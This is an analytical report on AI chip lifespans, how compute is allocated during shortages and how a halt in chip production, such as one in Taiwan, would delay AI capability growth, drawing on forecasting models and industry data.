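In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) attributes the 9% figure to a misreading of Meta's account of training Llama 3. Faulty processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about nine interruptions a year for every 100 chips. But most memory errors need only a restart, so an interruption rarely means a dead chip. Zeoli prefers figures from Delta, an American academic computing cluster, where technicians replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates come from only six replacements, about two of them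 H100s, and the H100s had run for only 146 days. They are good evidence that chips rarely fail early, but they do not show how often chips fail in their sixth year.

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the claim that these GPUs last "three years at the most" to an anonymous investor on Twitter, who was quoting an anonymous Google employee. He points to longer lifetimes in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest. Newer GPUs draw more power and may age faster, so Titan is only indirect evidence of how long they last.

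Cloud companies have also kept AI chips for a long time. Zeoli reports that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip came out, and that Microsoft had retired the V100 after eight years. The head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. Companies benefit from saying that their equipment lasts, but customers can see which chips are still available to rent.

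Owners may also retire a chip because it no longer earns enough. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) explains that an H100 becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work sells for, however well it still runs. It found little sign in rental prices of strong demand for older chips, but those prices then rose. By Patel's figures, the electricity for an H100 costs roughly ten cents an hour, while H100s rented for an average of $2.74 an hour on one index in October 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that the value of an H100 had risen over the past year and that Meta would probably keep using its chips after writing off their cost, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026).

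Whether owners retire working chips depends partly on whether power or chips are scarcer. In Goedecke's example, a B100 supposedly draws twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work. An owner with limited electricity could therefore get two and a half times as much computing from the same power by replacing A100s with B100s. If the owner cannot get B100s, there is no reason to remove the A100s. After a halt in chip production, chips would be scarcer than power almost everywhere, so owners would probably retire very few.

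Burry's main complaint is about accounting. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they spread the cost of their equipment over too many years. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong. An estimate of the compute stock depends on whether the chips are running, so it need not change even if Burry is right about profits.

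### Keeping old machines longer

Owners can delay retirements in a shortage. When memory ran short in 2026, Meta decided to keep some non-AI servers for seven years instead of six, according to UDN's *Meta延命伺服器！記憶體荒恐燒到2027年 非AI設備要多撐1年變7年*, a Taiwanese news report. Meta expected the annual failure rate to rise from 4.8% to 7.4%, and rejected an eighth year because too many machines would fail. ServerNews' *Meta✴ пришлось продлить срок службы серверов из-за дефицита памяти*, a Russian report, adds that Microsoft, Google and others had already extended their servers' lives.

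BGR's *Meta Is Taking On The RAM Crisis* reports that Meta also reuses memory from retired servers in new ones, where it makes up about a quarter of the total. The older memory is slower, so Meta uses it for data that its programs need less often.

Keeping old AI chips in use for longer can do little to make up for missing new ones. If the stock has been tripling each year, keeping six-year-old chips for a seventh year makes it only about 0.1% larger. Keeping ordinary servers for longer helps more, because their numbers have grown more slowly, and it leaves more new memory for AI.

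### How one developer can keep growing

A developer can add compute by taking chips from other users, even when the world's stock isn't growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study estimating that any one AI company owns 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. It concludes that large companies can sustain their growth for a time by capturing more of the stock. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave the same range, so the estimate predates that year's rapid growth.

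Ownership is also a poor measure of how much compute some developers can use, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch's estimates of how much compute each leading developer was using at the end of 2025 are a better guide. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide.

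| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Share of working stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

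Suppose the working stock had stopped growing at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year, so to keep that pace it would have needed to double its compute in six months. It would then have needed 22% of the world's stock, which is possible if other users give up enough chips. If all five developers had tried to grow at this pace, they would have needed 77% of the stock after six months and more than 150% after a year. A single leader might therefore keep growing through a short halt, but the leading developers as a group could not do so for long.

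As the leading developers take a larger share of compute in normal times, they have less room to increase that share when chip supply halts. A halt in 2028 could therefore slow them much sooner than the same halt would have in 2025.

Google DeepMind could get more compute from its parent company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 4 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two and a half times what DeepMind was using. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division. To move some of this to DeepMind, Google would have to break contracts with cloud customers, including Anthropic, or wait for them to expire.

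### Moving chips from customers to research

Developers can also protect their research compute by cutting inference. How far this goes depends on how they divide their chips beforehand.

Suppose a developer gives half its compute to research and had planned to triple its total within a year. It has 100 units when a six-month halt begins, and had expected to have 173 when it ends, including 87 for research. To give research 87 units with no new chips, it would have to cut customers' share from 50 units to 13. Few companies could cut service by nearly three quarters without losing much of the revenue that pays for their compute.

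Anthropic has less compute to move from customers to research, because it spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If its chips were divided in the same way and it had planned to triple them in a year, a six-month halt would leave its research compute about 21% below plan even if it stopped serving customers altogether.

Large training runs need many chips linked by fast networks, while a company can spread inference over smaller and older sites. According to the technology site SiliconANGLE, a typical chip spends its first two years on training, the next two answering users in real time and the last two on less urgent work. Moving older chips back to training would be less efficient. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a share sale, warns that its infrastructure could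 turn out to be poorly suited to its needs.

Gan, an economist, models whether a developer should take extra compute for safety research from customers or from research that makes AI more capable. In his model, taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, but each further cut hurts customers more than the last because they have less compute left. A developer facing a chip shortage would have the same reason to cut service first, and to start cutting research once service had become poor enough. The model is not evidence of what developers have done.

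Cloud companies have more options because they can train their own models, sell access to those models or rent out the chips. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) argues that when supply is short, these uses compete on return on investment. A cloud company might therefore rent chips to a competitor instead of using them for its own research.

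### Long-term contracts and higher bids

Most large buyers reserve compute years ahead. Latecomers also struggle to get factory capacity. The newsletter article *Sold Out* (AI Central, 2026) reports that Samsung introduced quotas on some of its production lines and gave priority to existing customers.

A contract for chips that are already running protects a developer well if chip production halts, but a contract for future chips only secures a place in the queue. Fast-growing developers are especially exposed because they depend more on future chips. OpenAI expected "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI, compared with 1.9 at the end of 2025. If the target was 12 gigawatts, 84% of that capacity had yet to open.

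A developer that needs compute sooner can pay more for chips someone else is using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without increasing the world's stock of chips. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and about half of what SpaceXAI was using.

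Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, according to the SpaceX prospectus cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Either side can cancel the agreement, so it would protect Anthropic less in a severe shortage than its end date suggests.

Google also rents from SpaceX, although it owns more AI compute than any other company. AI Central reports that Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, to meet demand for its Gemini models until more of its own capacity is ready. That is about $11.50 per chip per hour, compared with $6.75 for a B200 on Ornn's index in September. Google may be getting newer chips or additional services, so scarcity may not explain the whole difference.

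### Rationing in 2026

Some customers could not get enough AI capacity even though they could pay for it. According to AI Central, Google told Meta in March that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. The shortfall disrupted several of Meta's internal projects, and the company told employees to use AI more sparingly. Meta moved some of the work, such as content moderation, to its own Muse Spark model.

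Individual users mostly experienced the shortage as tighter usage limits. In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during weekday peak hours but left their weekly limits unchanged, according to CNAS. This encouraged people to work at other times, when some chips would otherwise have been less busy. Google changed Gemini's limits from a number of prompts to a measure that also counts each request's complexity and the conversation's length.

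Researchers at AI developers also compete for compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April that the company's "most intense internal conversations" were about how to divide it between teams. Sam Altman had said the previous November that OpenAI was holding back new features and models for lack of compute. These statements suggest that developers did not fully protect research from the shortage, though neither shows how much research they gave up.

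### Allocation between countries

When Nvidia decided in March 2026 to move TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin, it also changed which countries would get chips, because the H200s were for China and the Rubin orders came from American companies. A person familiar with the decision said Nvidia had to move on to "what it can achieve with certainty".

CNAS argues that every chip sold to China during a shortage leaves one fewer for the United States and its allies. American rules require exporters of H200s to certify that their sales do not take capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that anyone can credibly promise this, because older and newer AI chips draw on the same limited supplies of wafers, memory and packaging. Supporters of limited sales reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and so slow China's own chip industry.

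The amounts at stake are small compared with what a production halt would remove. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. If other countries had received all of those chips instead, their stock would have been about 5% larger. A stock that triples each year grows by that much in less than three weeks.

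A chip's location can also be misleading about who uses it. CNAS notes that most American chip exports go to data centres that American companies are building abroad, and those companies still decide who uses the chips. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore add to the compute available to a developer in California.

### Smaller firms and universities

Buyers without long contracts or large budgets are the most likely to lose access. ServerNews points out that if even Meta cannot get enough memory at an acceptable price, smaller companies can expect longer waits, incomplete orders and steeper price rises. Companies that rent chips by the hour also pay more as soon as rents rise, while those with fixed-price contracts do not. After the 35% rise in H100 rents that Ornn recorded, the same budget bought about a quarter fewer hours than a year earlier.

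University researchers depend on grants, so their budgets are often fixed. CNAS warns that rising prices could shut them out of research that needs a lot of compute, but gives no figures for projects cut or abandoned. Congress approved $30 million through the 2026 fiscal year for the National AI Research Resource, a US programme to help these researchers. CNAS compares this with the roughly $690 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest that year, or $23,000 for every dollar of public support.

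## How much capability growth slows when compute growth slows

A developer with less compute than it planned will train a weaker model than it planned, but its methods can still improve while it waits for chips. How far capabilities fall behind therefore depends on how heavily algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. Some researchers think the reliance is so heavy that capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth. Others think AI systems could soon improve algorithms quickly without new chips.

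Much of this research measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### When compute drives everything

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by assuming that time horizon depends on effective compute:

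time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the gain from better algorithms, and F is some function that turns effective compute into a horizon. They then assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is less than 1 if parallel experiments partly duplicate one another. Researchers do not appear in the equation because, in this model, compute is the only limit on their work.

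If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually grow at λ/β times that rate. When training and experimental compute also grow together, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

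These are continuous growth rates, so halving one means each doubling takes twice as long. If compute had been tripling each year, halving its growth rate would make it grow 1.7-fold a year (the square root of three), not 1.5-fold.

Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If researchers get two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Compute still accounts for most of the growth because it has grown much faster than staff and also contributes directly through training.

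### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores.

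A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The trend flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the biggest. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

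The fit supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it cannot test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, because algorithms were the same within each family. The historical record cannot show this either, because compute grew and algorithms improved steadily from 2019 to 2025, and the data would look the same whether compute caused the algorithmic progress or merely grew alongside it.

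### Forecasts to the 2030s

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these projections, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer because models reach any given horizon later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2029, for example, a milestone due at the start of 2030 would be delayed by one year, and one due at the start of 2033 by four years.

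The delays could be longer if compute has diminishing returns. A curved version of the model fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicts a delay of seven years instead of two in reaching the one-week horizon. But time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which is a reason to doubt the curved version.

OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the forecast. If it carries them out, compute growth will slow later and the delays will be shorter. But the plans may not result in more chips, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold expansion adds about a year to lead times, which suggests an earlier slowdown and longer delays. The dates of 2029 and 2033 are therefore best treated as an illustration of what a slowdown does.

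### Has compute grown fast enough to explain recent progress?

If time horizons are proportional to compute in this way, their faster growth since 2024 should have come with faster growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, about 3.3-fold a year. If the doubling time for time horizons has since fallen from seven months to four, compute would have to be growing about eightfold a year to keep pace.

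Compute has not grown that fast. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Because chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, this suggests that Anthropic's compute grew about fivefold a year and OpenAI's about fourfold. In Whitfill's model, those rates would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five or six. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

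Other improvements must explain the rest. By one estimate, the move to longer reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At a γ of 0.45, that would add about one and a half doublings of the horizon. AI coding tools may also have made research faster. A forecaster who assumes that capability growth is strictly proportional to compute growth would miss both effects, though either could be temporary.

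The data for 2026 are harder to interpret because developers paused some training over safety concerns. A pause delays new models without removing any chips, so capabilities would seem to respond less to compute than they really do. Developers may also have used the chips this freed up for other research, which would affect later models instead.

### When algorithms improve regardless of compute

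The simplest alternative treats algorithmic progress as something that continues at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Suppose compute is T months behind schedule. The delay in capability is then:

delay = T × gc ÷ (gc + ga)

gc and ga are the yearly growth rates of compute and algorithms, measured as the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a yearly tripling is a rate of 1.10. In normal times, effective compute grows at gc + ga. If compute lags by T years, effective compute falls short by gc × T, and dividing this gap by gc + ga gives the delay in years.

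If compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, each provides half the growth, so a six-month lag in compute delays capability by three months. These rates are reasonable for a first estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate for algorithms and for the compute used in experiments.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, however. The table shows how much this matters if compute triples each year.

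| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Delay from a six-month compute lag |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.7 months |
| 3-fold | 3.0 months |
| 6-fold | 2.3 months |
| 10-fold | 1.9 months |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that includes both pre-training and post-training. Whitfill and colleagues use METR's data to estimate a figure of about 3.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

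### What happens to experiments during a halt

Whitfill's proportional rule leaves out the experiments that developers can keep running on their existing chips during a halt. It describes the long run, after algorithmic progress has adjusted to a new rate of compute growth. The original equation for algorithms can also describe the adjustment period.

Suppose λ and β both equal 1, which is consistent with an estimate of 0.95 for their ratio at OpenAI. The gain from algorithms is then proportional to all the compute developers have ever used for experiments. In normal times this total triples each year, so it rises by 73% in six months. If the stock of chips stops growing for six months, developers keep running experiments at the same rate, and the total rises by 55%. Measured in logarithms, developers still make about 80% of the algorithmic progress they would normally have made in those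 six months.

The next table applies this to the six-month halt in the previous section. It assumes that compute and algorithms both normally triple each year and that research keeps a constant share of the compute stock. The figures show how many months capability is behind its old schedule.

| Time since the halt began | Compute returns to its old path: algorithms unaffected | Compute returns to its old path: algorithms depend on experiments | Compute stays six months late: algorithms unaffected | Compute stays six months late: algorithms depend on experiments |
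|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments makes little difference at the end of the halt. If compute stays six months late, though, the missing experiments add up, and the delay in capability approaches six months, as Whitfill's rule implies, but only after two or three years. If compute returns to its old path, capability recovers too, but the missing experiments slow the recovery.

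### Can researchers and AI labour replace experiments?

Researchers short of compute could try to learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early or testing ideas in smaller models. AI systems could do much of the same work if they became good enough. Whether this would make up for the missing compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If that elasticity is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

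*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If developers can easily replace labour with compute, they should have used far more compute per employee as a result.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which suggests that one can easily replace the other. But experiments also have to get bigger as models get bigger, so a given amount of compute can run fewer of them. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of experiments a developer could run near the size of its largest model, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically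 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, one per company and year, and the data are rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that experiments used far more of OpenAI's compute that year than final training runs did. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody knows whether it was. When Whitfill and Wu measured the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, so even the conclusion that labour and compute are good substitutes depends on how that price is measured.

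For a short halt, the choice of elasticity matters less than this disagreement suggests. At the end of the six-month halt, developers have 58% of the compute they had planned. If compute and labour count equally, algorithmic progress is then 22% slower than planned with an elasticity of 2.58 and 25% slower with 0.7. It slows by as much as 42% only if the elasticity is near zero.

Even the near-zero estimate may not imply a large slowdown if compute stops growing. In the version of the model that produced it, the number of large experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. If both stop growing, the ratio stays the same, and developers can run as many large experiments as they had planned, although each is smaller than planned. The estimate therefore gives less support to the claim that a chip shortage would slow research than to the claim that AI labour could not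 speed up research without more compute.

### The case for a software-led acceleration

In a software-led acceleration, AI systems would improve algorithms, which would make AI systems more capable and so able to improve algorithms even faster, all on existing chips. Whitfill's time-horizon model rules this out by assumption. Tom Davidson argues that such an acceleration is plausible in his essay for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

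Davidson looks at how fast algorithms could improve if developers had unlimited AI researchers but no additional compute. The answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which have equal weight in the figures below.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
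| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Epoch AI argued for a low limit, citing an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Economists usually estimate such elasticities from roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas an AI acceleration might multiply research labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Companies also find better ways to use a plentiful input over time, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

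Davidson also points out that developers can run more experiments as algorithms become more efficient. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. One objection is that only near-frontier experiments matter, and those need more compute as the largest models grow. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute.

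The reply is a strong objection to a hard limit on near-frontier experiments. Davidson's case is weaker where he infers the elasticity from his judgement that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, because the maximum speed is what is in dispute. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum version of the essay, he also accepts that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit, which counts against the simplest bottleneck model. He finds this argument less persuasive if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters.

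Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an acceleration would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If this happened, a six-month chip halt would do little to delay capabilities.

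AI systems that do research also need chips, however. A developer that cut its experiments to run more of these systems would be moving scarce compute from one part of research to another. The benefit would depend largely on how much compute it could take from serving customers instead.

### How much compute past innovations needed

Another way to judge how much researchers need growing compute is to look at past innovations. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments that each original paper reported.

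Many innovations needed little compute. The experiments reported in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do this in about a day and a half. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways to get the same mathematical result, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. Barnett found that researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36 innovations.

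However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required rose about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four days. That would still be a small job for a company like OpenAI, which was using the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025.

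Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and often the later tests of whether a method still works in a much larger model. They also leave out post-training and everything that closed developers keep secret. A laboratory may have to test many bad ideas to find a good one, which would help explain why experiments take up so much of its compute even though the published ones use little. Given his results, though, a short halt is unlikely to stop algorithmic progress. Developers would mainly have to postpone experiments that needed chips due in the following months.

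Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports University of Chicago research which found that the methods that help most at large scale need the most compute to find and validate. Counting innovations equally, as Barnett does, may therefore understate how much progress depends on compute.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithms also become more useful with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without important innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design.

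The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach one level of performance, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level, which takes more compute. Extending this trend to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives a saving of about 350-fold, although the Transformer dates from 2017. Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from using an old invention at a larger scale.

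Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. They attribute 88% of this, measured in logarithms, to the move to Transformers and a better division of compute between larger models and more training data. The benefits of both changes depended on scale. Most of the other innovations they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at any scale, but together added comparatively little.

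If a share s of algorithmic progress appears only when compute grows, the delay formula becomes:

delay = T × (gc + s × ga) ÷ (gc + ga)

With equal growth rates and s at 0.88, a six-month compute lag delays capability by 5.6 months instead of three. This loss would begin immediately, while the loss from missing experiments builds up over years. Dependence on scale is therefore the main reason even a short halt could delay capability by nearly as long as it delays compute.

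There are good reasons not to use 88% as the forecast, though. The largest Transformers in the study had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the researchers extrapolated to vastly larger models. The study covers pre-training up to 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning methods behind many recent gains. Most of the 88% also comes from a single design change, the adoption of the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of algorithmic gains to it, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study, attributed only about 20%. The earlier study treated the Transformer's compute saving as a constant factor of seven and acknowledged that this might be too low.

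Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large models, but suggest that developers may have chosen to pursue that kind of progress. A developer that expects ten times as much compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale. If it expected no increase, it might look for methods that made better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. A long shortage would give developers time to change direction, but a six-month halt probably would not, especially if they expected chip supplies to resume.

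If developers could not find such methods, a permanent halt in compute growth could eventually stop capabilities from improving. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which better algorithms help only until they need more compute than developers have. Any discovered after that point have no effect until developers get more chips.

### How much AI already speeds up its own development

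Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to improving itself without additional compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Recent productivity gains per point appear to be smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude models made them four times as productive, which the researchers consider very likely an overestimate. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, so even if the whole fourfold increase occurred over that period, productivity grew by only about 9% per point.

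The 15% threshold rests on uncertain estimates, and the gain per point has probably been rising. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But a METR experiment suggests that spending more on AI agents to do research soon brings diminishing returns. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on compute per attempt.

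Below the threshold, AI help with research could make a compute shock slightly worse, because a developer whose next model arrives late has weaker AI help in developing the one after that. Above the threshold, AI could keep accelerating progress without more chips, so the shock would matter much less.

Better evidence would have to come from the developers. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their results. This would be expensive, so they propose first asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. New theory alone may not help much. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*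 (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

### Choosing a model for short and long shocks

For a halt of up to about a year, the delay formula is the better starting point, because developers keep their chips and continue to run experiments. If growth rates are equal and gains from algorithms do not depend on scale, the delay at the end of the halt is about half the compute lag. A forecaster should raise this estimate to allow for missing experiments and gains that appear only at scale. The full compute lag is a sensible upper limit unless the halt also interrupts research in other ways, for example by delaying a new generation of chips.

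Whitfill's proportional rule best fits a slowdown that lasts several years, such as one caused by lost factories, falling investment or longer lead times, because algorithmic progress then has time to slow as well. But the rule may overstate the delay, since developers also have time to find methods that need less compute. It would not hold at all if AI research became self-sustaining.

Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts any path of compute growth into a forecast of time horizons. The tool would mislead a forecaster who entered a six-month halt in compute growth, because its underlying model applies the long-run relationship between compute and time horizons immediately. It would forecast no growth in time horizons for those six months, even though developers would still be improving their algorithms on the chips they had.

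## A worked estimate: a halt to chip production in Taiwan

Suppose chip production in Taiwan stops on 1 January 2027. A blockade, a war or a very strong earthquake could cause this, and the harm to people would matter far more than a delay to AI. This section estimates only how many AI chips the world would lose and how far behind schedule AI capabilities would fall.

### What Taiwan makes and what others could replace

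Taiwan produces over 90% of the world's most advanced chips for AI, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. TSMC also does all of its own advanced packaging there. It plans to open its first packaging plant abroad, in Arizona, by 2029 (UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*).

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* says that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the state in 2026 and that AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. These figures don't show how many AI chips the fab could make, because AI chips are larger and far fewer fit on a wafer. In July the fab produced some of the first American-made logic for Nvidia's GB300, but the chips still had to fly to Taiwan for packaging, according to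 Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*.

In January 2027 Arizona could therefore supply logic for Blackwell but not for Rubin, which needs the 3-nanometre process. The second fab is expected to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. TSMC will start moving machines into the third fab in September 2027 and aims for volume production there by the end of the decade, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The company has pledged $265 billion to American projects in all, but AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC has no timeline for spending the money.

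Packaging will take longer to arrive. In June, the American company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Amkor expects to start production in early 2028, but UDN describes its role as packaging Apple's chips and helping with the later steps of CoWoS. GlobalFoundries will make interposers in New York state from the first half of 2028, but its agreement doesn't cover attaching the logic and HBM to them (Tom's Hardware, *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*). A complete CoWoS line outside Taiwan may not exist before 2029.

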